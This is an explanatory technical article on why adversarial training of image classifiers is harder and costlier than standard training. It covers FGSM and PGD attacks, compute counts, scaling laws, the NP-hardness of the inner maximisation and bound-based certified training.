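# Why adversarial training is harder than standard training: the inner maximisation and the cost of robust learning

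## What adversarial training adds to standard training

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to give the right answer even when someone makes small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. It is the standard practical defence against such changes, but it is harder than standard training in several respects, starting with its objective. Standard training lowers the model's error on each example as it stands, while adversarial training lowers the error on the worst version of the example that a fixed rule allows. Finding that version is itself an optimisation problem, and there is a new one for every example at every training step.

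### Standard training

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a score for each possible label; its prediction is the label with the highest score. In a neural network the function depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights θ. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. It is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when the network is confident and wrong. Standard training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over N training examples:

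minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Nobody solves this exactly for a large network. The usual procedure draws a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch, and computes the gradient of its average loss with respect to the weights. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the procedure moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Each gradient step takes one run forward through the network to get the loss and one run backward to get the derivatives.

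The backward run can continue one layer further, to the input. This gives a different gradient, with one entry per pixel: the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel changed. Standard training doesn't need this second gradient, but an attacker can use it.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early cases to 2004, when researchers fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) extended the attack to deep networks, as a search for the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong label. The paper described the exact search as hard and used a general-purpose optimiser to approximate it.

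That optimiser was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step along the input gradient, which made adversarial training practical. Their objective gave half its weight to the loss on the original example and half to the loss on the altered one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their standard network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and after adversarial training the figure was 17.9%. They also trained networks on random noise of the same maximum size, and those still failed on 86.2% and 90.4% of the altered images, depending on the kind of noise. So the benefit came from choosing the change badly on purpose. Exposure to small changes in general did almost nothing. (The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so 17.9% says little about stronger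 attacks.)

### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form it has kept since. They dropped the mixture and trained only on the worst case:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max over δᵢ in S of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here δ is the change added to an input, and S is the set of changes the adversary may make. The inner maximisation searches S for the δ that gives the highest loss with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the robust loss, which is this highest loss averaged over the data. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them from 1939.

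The perturbation set is the set of allowed altered inputs x + δ. For images, it is commonly every point within a radius ε of x in the L∞ norm, so each pixel value may change independently by at most ε. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the result must still be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Other possible sets include small rotations of the picture and changes of bounded Euclidean length. Any guarantee of robustness covers only the chosen set. If the inner maximum is low for some input, then no allowed change to that input can produce a high loss. This conclusion requires the true maximum, because a search that stops before reaching it finds a lower loss than some allowed change would produce.

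### Two ways to search

Goodfellow and colleagues take this single step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For an input x with label y, it works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g of L(f(x), y) with respect to x.
2. Set δ = ε · sign(g), so that every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. An attack with K steps of size α is called PGD-K.

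1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point of the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient g of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to δ.
3. Replace δ with δ + α · sign(g).
4. Project back into the set. For an L∞ radius this only means clipping each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Go back to step 2 until K steps are done.

The attack increases the loss, so "descent" in its name refers to descent on the negative of the loss. Adversarial training then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using x + δ in place of x. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Those settings became a common reference point.

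Adversarial training is called single-step if its attack takes one gradient step and multi-step if it takes several. Each extra step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. According to *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), this added computation is what keeps multi-step training from scaling to large datasets and deep networks.

Researchers use the same attacks to evaluate the finished model. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a named attack, so it depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, as the search became more thorough. Because a still more thorough search might find more errors, any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper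 limit on the model's accuracy against the true worst case.

Most researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model among them has 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images.

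### The idealised version

Theorems about robust learning usually concern an idealised version of training in which nothing is approximated. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) let the perturbation set U(x) be any non-empty set of inputs. A classifier makes a robust error on an example if it mislabels at least one member of U(x). Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) picks, from a fixed collection of classifiers (the hypothesis class), one that makes the fewest robust errors on the training set. If U(x) contains only x itself, robust error becomes ordinary error and RERM becomes the textbook account of standard training.

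Practical adversarial training differs from RERM in three ways. It minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, uses whatever perturbations an attack finds instead of the exact inner maximum, and returns the classifier that gradient steps reach instead of the exact best one. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) calls RERM a formalisation of adversarial training, while *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) treats practical adversarial training as a heuristic for RERM. The second description is probably safer. A better attack will not rescue adversarial training on a task where RERM fails, because RERM already solves the inner maximisation exactly. Even where RERM succeeds, it remains open whether training with a rough attack comes close to the same result.

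### Where the inner problem is easy

For linear classifiers, the inner maximisation has an exact one-line solution. A linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, predicts the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. Its margin on an example with true label y is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), rises as the margin falls, so the adversary maximises the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

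A change δ shifts the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum with one term for each coordinate. Under an L∞ radius no coordinate restricts any other, so the worst change can be worked out one coordinate at a time. Each entry of δ should have size ε and the sign that hurts, which costs the margin ε|wⱼ| for coordinate j. Added up, the loss of margin is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The robust loss on the example is therefore

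ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)),

which is the form that Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use in their analysis.

For example, if w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.3, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1 and the loss is 0.313. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the worst allowed change reduces the margin by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, to 0.1, and raises the loss to 0.644.

FGSM finds this point in one step. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is a negative multiple of w, about (−0.54, 0.27), so its signs are (−1, +1) and the attack moves x to (0.7, 1.3). The margin there is 1.4 − 1.3 = 0.1, which is the minimum. One step is enough because the loss gradient of a linear model has the same direction everywhere, so recomputing it partway would not change the result.

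The formula also shows why small changes to the inputs can change the score so much. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the adversary can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each input's change stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and a radius of 8/255, the margin drops by about 0.96.

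The calculation changes little for other norms. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) gives the general rule for linear models, which replaces ‖w‖₁ with the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. If δ may have Euclidean length up to 0.3, the dual norm is also Euclidean. In the example it equals √5, or about 2.24, and the margin falls to 0.33. For regression, the same term is added to the absolute error instead of being subtracted from the margin.

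The extra term resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. In adversarial training, however, the term sits inside the logistic function. As Goodfellow and colleagues observed, its influence can fade once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty applies regardless of the margin.

In the linear case, the inner maximisation takes almost no computation, but adversarial training can still be harder than standard training. For standard logistic regression on data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent with a large constant step size may make the loss oscillate at first, but after a certain point the loss falls steadily. Feng and Paudice prove that this is not guaranteed in adversarial training. For any radius above zero and any number of training steps, they construct a dataset on which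 the loss after that many steps is still above its lowest value by an amount that depends only on the radius. On those datasets the loss also rises again infinitely often. This is a worst-case result about rates. On any one dataset that a linear rule can separate robustly, the loss still goes to zero, at roughly one over the number of steps. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the outer minimisation, and would remain even if the inner maximisation were solved perfectly.

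The inner problem is hard because the network is nonlinear. Consider a toy network with one input and two ReLU units, whose margin for the label +1 is 0.2 + |x − 0.1|. At x = 0 the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. The loss rises to the right, so FGSM with ε = 0.3 moves to x = 0.3, but this makes the example easier, raising the margin to 0.4 and lowering the loss to 0.513. The true worst case is x = 0.1, where the loss is 0.598, and PGD reaches it in two steps of 0.05. If the loss had several peaks, small steps could end at the wrong one, and finding the highest peak with certainty is impractical for networks of realistic size.

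### What "harder" can mean

In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter listed the drawbacks of robustness on one slide: more difficult optimisation, larger models, possibly more training data, and possibly worse performance by standard measures. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

Each weight update may take more computation, because the attack has to compute its own gradients before training can compute the gradient that changes the weights. Robust learning may need more examples to reach a given robust error than standard learning needs to reach the same ordinary error, even with unlimited computing time. Even with plenty of examples, there may be no algorithm, including adversarial training, that can learn a robust classifier from them in reasonable time. A robust classifier may have to be a larger model, since a boundary that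 avoids a whole box around each training point can need more bends than one that only separates the points. The most robust classifier may also make more mistakes on unaltered inputs than a standard one does, regardless of the amount of data, computing time or model size.

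## How much computation the inner maximisation costs

The usual way to estimate how much computation adversarial training needs is to count passes, where one pass runs a minibatch forward and backward through the network. A weight update in standard training takes one pass. An update with PGD-K takes K + 1 passes, one for each of the K attack steps and one for the weight update itself. *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the total for a whole run as (K + 1)MT, where M is the number of minibatches in an epoch (one trip through the training set) and T is the number of epochs.

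CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In minibatches of 128, that makes 391 updates per epoch, or 39,100 over 100 epochs. Standard training takes one forward-backward pass per update, or 39,100 in total. FGSM adds one pass per update, which brings the total to 78,200, and PGD-10 adds ten, which brings it to 430,100. Because the number of passes grows linearly with the number of attack steps, K, taking fewer steps shortens training. Wang and colleagues cut the training time of existing methods by up to 60% by starting with few steps and adding more as training went on.

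### A finer count

A backward pass carries the gradient back through the layers and computes the gradient for each layer's weights. Each of these tasks takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit, a standard update takes 3 units. An attack step needs only the gradient at the input, so it can skip the weight gradients and takes 2 units. An update with PGD-10 then takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units, which is about 7.7 times as much as a standard update, instead of the 11 times we would get by counting each attack step as a full update. For K attack steps, the ratio is (2K + 3)/3.

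This saving disappears if the program computes the weight gradients during the attack and discards them. The total is then 33 units, and the ratio returns to 11.

The choice of loss matters too. Many of the most robust models use a loss called TRADES, which compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the original. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations in such an update with ten attack steps. The attack takes 20 units, plus 1 to get the output on the original image. The weight update then costs 6 units instead of 3, because it has to process both versions of every image. The total is 27 units, or nine times a standard update. (Better code could save one unit by reusing the output on the original image.)

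The inner maximisation adds computation to training but not to prediction, which takes one forward pass, as in a standard network of the same size. Testing a model under attack does take more computation. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate that a test with 20 to 100 PGD steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much as ordinary prediction, which agrees with the figure of two units per step.

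### Measured training times

Two sets of timings show how well these counts predict actual training time. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that training Wide ResNet-34, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 took 233 minutes with standard training and 2,713 minutes with PGD-10. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) reports that an epoch on MNIST with a much smaller network took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, and attributes the 5.4 seconds to standard training. The table gives these times as multiples of the standard training time.

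| Attack steps | Pass count | Finer count | Zhang and colleagues, measured | Johnson and Rim, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | – | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.9 | – |
| 5 | 6 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 41 | 27.7 | – | 20.5 |

One set of measurements is higher than both counts, and the other is lower than both. In the CIFAR-10 runs, each extra attack step added about 225 minutes, almost as long as the whole standard run, so skipping the weight gradients seems to have saved little or nothing. The same line gives about 457 minutes that do not depend on K, roughly twice the time of standard training. Validation may explain part of this fixed time, because researchers often test the network under attack while it trains. A 20-step attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes as much computation as four extra attack steps on the 50,000 training images.

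On MNIST, each attack step added about half the time of a standard epoch, less than the two thirds the finer count predicts. A standard epoch also includes work that the attack doesn't repeat, such as loading images and applying the weight update. With a small network and only 30 images in a minibatch, this work probably accounts for much of the 5.4 seconds. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) also warns that training time depends on data-reading speed as well as the algorithm.

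Training time seems to grow reliably in a straight line with the number of attack steps. *TAET* (2025), a method for datasets in which some classes are rare, reports epoch times of 54, 85, 208 and 270 seconds for 5, 10, 30 and 40 steps. These fit 23 + 6.2K seconds almost exactly, where K is the number of steps. The size of the fixed part relative to the time per step varies between set-ups, so a multiplier measured on one machine is a poor guide to the multiplier on another.

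### Steps in sequence, and memory

More hardware gives only a limited speedup. The images in a minibatch don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can attack them all at once, and the work can be split across several GPUs. But the K steps have to run one after another, since each starts from the perturbation the previous step produced. A PGD-10 update therefore needs eleven forward and backward passes in sequence, however many GPUs there are.

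Johnson and Rim avoid the sequence of attack steps by dropping the search. A ReLU network behaves like a linear function close to any given input, and they use the pattern of active units to compute a few directions in which the output is especially sensitive. Training then penalises large output changes along those directions. The calculations for different layers are independent, so they can run in parallel. An epoch took 12.7 seconds, equivalent to about 2.8 attack steps. On MNIST, the resulting network matched three-step training for perturbations of up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length. At 15%, it was 15.7 percentage points behind 40-step training, as one would expect from a method that describes the network only close to the original image.

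The attack adds much less to memory than to time. Training has to store each layer's output until the backward pass has used it, and these outputs usually take up most of the memory. An attack step can discard its stored outputs once it has the input gradient, so the next step reuses the same space. Only the perturbation must be kept between steps, and for 128 CIFAR-10 images in 32-bit numbers it takes about 1.6 megabytes. Peak memory should therefore stay close to that of standard training, whatever the value of K. TRADES is an exception, because its weight update processes the original and altered images together and so stores about twice as much. Ordinary adversarial training treats the finished perturbation as a constant. If it differentiated through the attack steps instead, memory would grow with K.

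### Larger models and longer runs

The factor of nine applies to every update. This is manageable when a standard run takes an hour, but the recipes that give the most robust models also use larger networks and far more images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in their training runs was very close to 7,822 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of images processed, counting repeats. The corresponding rule for standard training of language models is 6 × N × D. Adversarial training accounts for only a factor of nine in this gap. The remaining factor of about 145 arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

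By this formula, adversarial training takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOPs for a network with 53 million weights that processes 5 million images (100 epochs of CIFAR-10), and about 2.5 × 10^20 for one with 316 million weights that processes 100 million images. Standard training would take a ninth of the computation in each case, but the attack adds about 120 times as much computation in the second as in the first.

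Both of these sizes come from the experiments to which Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and of the dataset:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, so it mixes ordinary and robust performance. The training images came from generative models because CIFAR-10 is far too small, and B and E depend on how realistic those images are. For one of the better generators, the best model size grew as the 0.48 power of the computation and the best number of images as the 0.52 power. With 100 times the computation, the best model would therefore be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images.

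The law indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its compute budget, and Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robust accuracy with 20% fewer FLOPs. Their best network processed 500 million images, took more than 10^21 FLOPs to train, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two years later, the top CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scored less than two percentage points higher.

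The fit also predicts steeply diminishing returns. For the same generator, the fitted loss at 10^25 FLOPs is 0.61, while the floor is 0.56. Even with perfectly realistic training images, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs of the time. I would not put much weight on the exact number, because it extrapolates to about four billion times the compute of the largest run used in the fit, which covers only one dataset and one family of networks.

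Since then, adversarial training has moved to much larger datasets. CLIP models learn to match images with captions from the web, and training one takes a lot of computation even without an attack. Earlier work therefore took a finished CLIP model and briefly trained it adversarially on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Even this can take a lot of computation. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports about 10 hours on one A100 GPU for a smaller CLIP model, and about six days on four of them for a larger one.

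In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues used adversarial training from the start on a web dataset of roughly a billion images. They limited the compute by combining short attacks with small images. The first stage used images 112 pixels wide and two attack steps, the second 224 pixels and three steps, and the last 336 pixels and four steps. By the finer count, the attack multiplies the compute for an update by only 2.3, 3 and 3.7 in these stages. The first stage also needs less compute because the network cuts each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so it has 64 patches to process instead of the 256 or 576 in the later stages. An image network of this design has about 630 million weights, so a rough estimate for the second stage is 3 × 10^21 FLOPs per billion images. That is more than the record CIFAR-10 model would need for its whole training run, going by the published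 order of magnitude. The finished model classified 60.0% of ImageNet test images correctly at a radius of 4/255, against 42.5% for the best of the earlier models in the comparison.

For text models, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports up to about 40 hours on four H100 GPUs.

### Attacking fewer examples

Much of the attack's computation may be unnecessary. Hou and colleagues found that after the first few attack steps, the values inside a network change little from one step to the next, especially in robust networks. Their attack recomputes a layer only where its input has changed by more than a threshold and otherwise reuses the earlier result. Adversarial training with this attack gave comparable accuracy with 30% of the original computation.

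Another option is to vary the number of attack steps by image. Some images cross the decision boundary after a step or two, while others are so far from it that ten steps fail to push them across. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) describes Friendly Adversarial Training as stopping the attack on an image once it has found a suitable misclassified version. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) warn in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* that stopping early can leave hard examples with too weak an attack.

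Ye and colleagues instead run the full ten steps on a quarter of each minibatch and train on the other images unaltered. They favour images with a small margin, where the score for the correct label is close to the highest score for any other label. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 40.25% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every image. Picking the quarter at random gave 30.23%, so the choice of images matters a good deal. Whether selection matches full adversarial training is less clear, because the 38.02% baseline is well below what Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 (though with a different network and a 20-step attack).

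By the finer count, attacking a quarter of the images should cut the computation by about 60%, but training time fell by only 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes. Ye and colleagues nevertheless describe this as nearly a twofold reduction.

### Using idle hardware

A likely reason for the shortfall is that giving a GPU less work doesn't always reduce the running time. Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, note that each call to the attack has fixed overhead, such as launching operations and allocating memory. If the network is small and the GPU is powerful, this overhead takes up most of the time, and attacking fewer images saves almost none. On four RTX 6000 GPUs, PGD-10 training of ResNet-18, a network with 11 million weights, took 162 minutes on CIFAR-10. BulletTrain, which attacks only the 20 to 40% of images closest to the decision boundary,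 took 173 minutes.

Zhan and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the GPUs more work at once. On their machine, attacking six minibatches together took about as long as attacking one. Their method, AttackRider, therefore attacks six together, shuffles the altered images, splits them into six minibatches again and updates the weights on each in turn. If an attack takes ten units of time and an update takes one, six ordinary rounds take 66 units and AttackRider takes 16, which would make it about four times as fast. The measured time fell from 162 minutes to 47, or 3.4 times as fast.

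However, all but the first of the six updates use perturbations computed for slightly older weights. This barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 46.77% against 46.72% before, and only slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 84.76% to 83.99%. Making one large update instead of six small ones was faster still, at 32 minutes, but accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to 42.58%.

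The speed-up shrinks when the GPUs have less idle capacity. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels, the same GPUs could process only two minibatches at once, and training time fell from 340 minutes to 228. For a Wide ResNet on a single RTX 4090, an eighth of a minibatch was enough to keep the GPU busy. Zhan and colleagues do not recommend the method for large pretrained models or for training with large minibatches, which leave little capacity idle. In those cases, attacking fewer images should save time roughly in proportion.

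## Why the exact maximum is out of reach, and how it is bounded

However many steps an attack takes, it finds a perturbation with a high loss but does not show that the loss is the highest possible. This matters because the loss of a neural network is not concave in the perturbation. A concave function curves downwards everywhere, so it has no minor peaks, and small uphill steps lead to the top from any starting point. A network with one input and two units is enough to show the consequences of a non-concave loss.

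A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Let the loss be

L(δ) = ReLU(δ) + 3 · ReLU(−δ − 0.5),

with δ anywhere from −1 to 1. The first unit switches on to the right of 0 and the second to the left of −0.5. In between, both are off and the loss is zero. From δ = 0.1, gradient ascent moves right until it reaches the edge of the set at δ = 1, where L = 1. From δ = −0.2 it doesn't move at all, because the gradient there is zero. The true maximum is 1.5, at δ = −1, and only a start to the left of −0.5 leads to it. Such starts make up a quarter of the set, so ten uniform random starts all miss the maximum with probability 0.75^10, or about 6%. (Real networks may be kinder: Liang and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that gradient attacks often end close to the highest value.)

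The logistic loss of a linear classifier is not concave in δ either, but it depends on δ only through w·δ, so the adversary can maximise the loss by pushing that number as far as possible in one direction. In a network with hidden units, a change in δ that switches one unit on may switch another off.

### Up to 2ⁿ linear pieces

Once we fix which units are on and which are off, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input. A network with n units therefore divides the perturbation set into at most 2ⁿ pieces, with every score linear on each piece. The two units above allow four combinations, but only three occur, since no δ is both above 0 and below −0.5. The maximum on each piece is easy to find: 1.5 on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The exact maximum is the largest of these, 1.5.

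The same method works for any ReLU classifier. For each piece and each wrong label, linear programming finds the point where that label's score is highest relative to the correct label's score. The number of pieces makes this hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has only five inputs and 300 ReLU units, but 300 units allow 2^300 on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of these never occur, but a solver still has to rule them out.

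### A logic formula inside a network

Katz and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every ReLU network whether some input satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. They showed that this problem is NP-complete by turning any 3-SAT formula into an instance of it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

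The encoding represents true as 1 and false as 0.

1. For "not x", the network computes 1 − x.
2. For a clause, it adds up the three terms to get s and computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s). This is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
3. It adds up the results for all n clauses. The total is n only if every clause holds.

For the clause above, the input (0, 0, 1) gives s = 0 and a result of 0, while (1, 1, 0) gives s = 3 and a result of 1.

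Setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy every clause without giving a true/false assignment, because s would equal 1.5 in each. Katz and colleagues add extra units to rule out values far from 0 and 1, but the constraint as printed also accepts 0.5. The theorem still holds, because we can instead subtract x − ReLU(2x − 1) from the total for each variable. This penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

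With that change the network has a single output, which reaches n if and only if the formula has a solution. Each input can take any value from 0 to 1, so the allowed inputs form the L∞ perturbation set of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, …, 0.5). Anyone who could always find the exact inner maximum could therefore also solve 3-SAT. In practice, one forward run is enough to confirm that an adversarial example works, but no comparably short check is known for confirming that none exists.

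NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks and inputs, so it does not show that the maximum is hard to find for a trained network and an ordinary photograph. It also concerns attacks on a finished network, not the difficulty of learning a robust one. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore or discard many units in the aircraft networks, which shrank the search by an order of magnitude or more. Even networks built from logic formulas are not always hard to verify. The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, encoded much as described here. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all of them.

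### Bounds from below and above

An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum. In the two-unit example, the ascent from 0.1 gives a bound of 1. Even strong attacks may give a looser bound than necessary. Liang and colleagues ran two of the attacks in AutoAttack well past their default iteration limits on images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For most images, the attacks found their best value after the default settings would have stopped them. Even the longer limits, of 500 and 1,000 iterations, may have been too short for some images.

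An upper bound has to cover every allowed perturbation, including those that no attack has tried. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which is called interval bound propagation (IBP) when applied to neural networks. It replaces each number in the network with a range and carries the ranges forward one layer at a time. To compute the top of the range for a weighted sum, IBP uses the top of each input range with a positive weight and the bottom of each with a negative weight. For a ReLU unit, it applies the ReLU to both ends of the range.

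In the example, δ lies in [−1, 1], so the first unit's output lies in [0, 1]. The second unit's input, −δ − 0.5, lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5], and three times that lies in [0, 1.5]. Adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 2.5. No single δ reaches this value, because the first unit peaks at δ = 1 and the second at δ = −1. Interval arithmetic treats the units as if they could peak together, and in a deep network this kind of overestimate accumulates from layer to layer.

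Tighter relaxations keep track of how each unit depends on the input. A common one puts a straight line over each ReLU, joining its values at the two ends of its input range. Here the lines are 0.5(δ + 1) for the first unit and 0.25(1 − δ) for the second. The bound on the loss becomes

0.5(δ + 1) + 0.75(1 − δ) = 1.25 − 0.25δ,

whose highest value on the set is 1.5, exactly the true maximum. With more inputs and layers the lines usually leave a gap, although a smaller one than intervals do.

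The gap matters when a guarantee depends on it. Suppose the network makes a mistake whenever L exceeds 2. The attack correctly finds no mistake. The bound of 1.5 proves that none exists, but the interval bound of 2.5 is too loose to prove it. If the threshold is 1.2 instead, the attack from 0.1 still finds nothing, but it has missed a real adversarial example.

### Exact solvers

Modern exact solvers combine relaxations with splitting, a method known as branch and bound. If the upper bound is too loose to give an answer, the solver picks a unit and bounds the loss separately for the cases where it is on and off. In the example, splitting the first unit is enough to find the maximum, even with interval arithmetic. If δ is positive, the second unit is off and the loss is at most 1. If δ is zero or negative, the first unit contributes nothing and the loss is at most 1.5. The loss L reaches 1.5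 at δ = −1, so 1.5 is the exact maximum.

The number of splits a solver needs depends on how many units can change state within the perturbation set, and therefore on the radius. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved robustness at five increasing radii, and the proofs took 6, 221, 1,331, 4,344 and 14,560 seconds.

Eight years later, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu questions in the competition, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The table gives the 2025 results for the ACAS Xu networks and some larger ones. A question counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

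| Networks | Weights | Questions | Solved by α,β-CROWN, the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

(Another tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors in other tools' counterexamples, 19 of those proofs turned out to be wrong.)

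The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions are easier because they let the adversary change only one pixel. The transformers are tiny, but their attention layers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The choice of questions also affects the scores. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 questions and left out every image that a plain relaxation could already verify, so 64.5% understates how the solver would do on ordinary test images. However, the CIFAR-100 networks were trained using relaxations, which makes them unusually easy to verify for their size.

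*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, up from seven. α,β-CROWN won again, and a verifier that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent came second. However, the image networks were the same size as before, with at most 3.8 million weights in the CIFAR-100 set, while adversarial training now uses networks with hundreds of millions.

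Adversarially trained networks are especially hard to certify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes that verifiers still fail to certify them in a reasonable time, despite steady progress in the algorithms. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, mention successful proofs for small adversarially trained networks.

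Using an exact solver inside the training loop is even less feasible. The competition allowed 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 question. At that rate, one epoch of CIFAR-10 would take 58 days on a single machine. The solver would still leave many images undecided, and the weights would have changed long before the epoch ended.

### Training on the upper bound

A relaxation takes little enough computation to run at every update. IBP uses about two matrix products per layer where an ordinary forward pass uses one, so it roughly doubles the computation of a standard update. PGD-10 multiplies the computation of a standard update by about 7.7.

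Certified training therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the lower bound that an attack provides. For each training example, it computes the lowest score the correct label could get in the perturbation set and the highest score each other label could get. It then calculates the loss as if all these scores occurred together, which gives a value at least as high as the true worst-case loss.

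In the two-unit example, if the attack ends at δ = 1, the second unit is off, so its weights get no gradient and training does not change the true maximum at δ = −1. Lowering the interval bound of 2.5 instead adjusts the weights of both units, because the bound includes both at their peaks.

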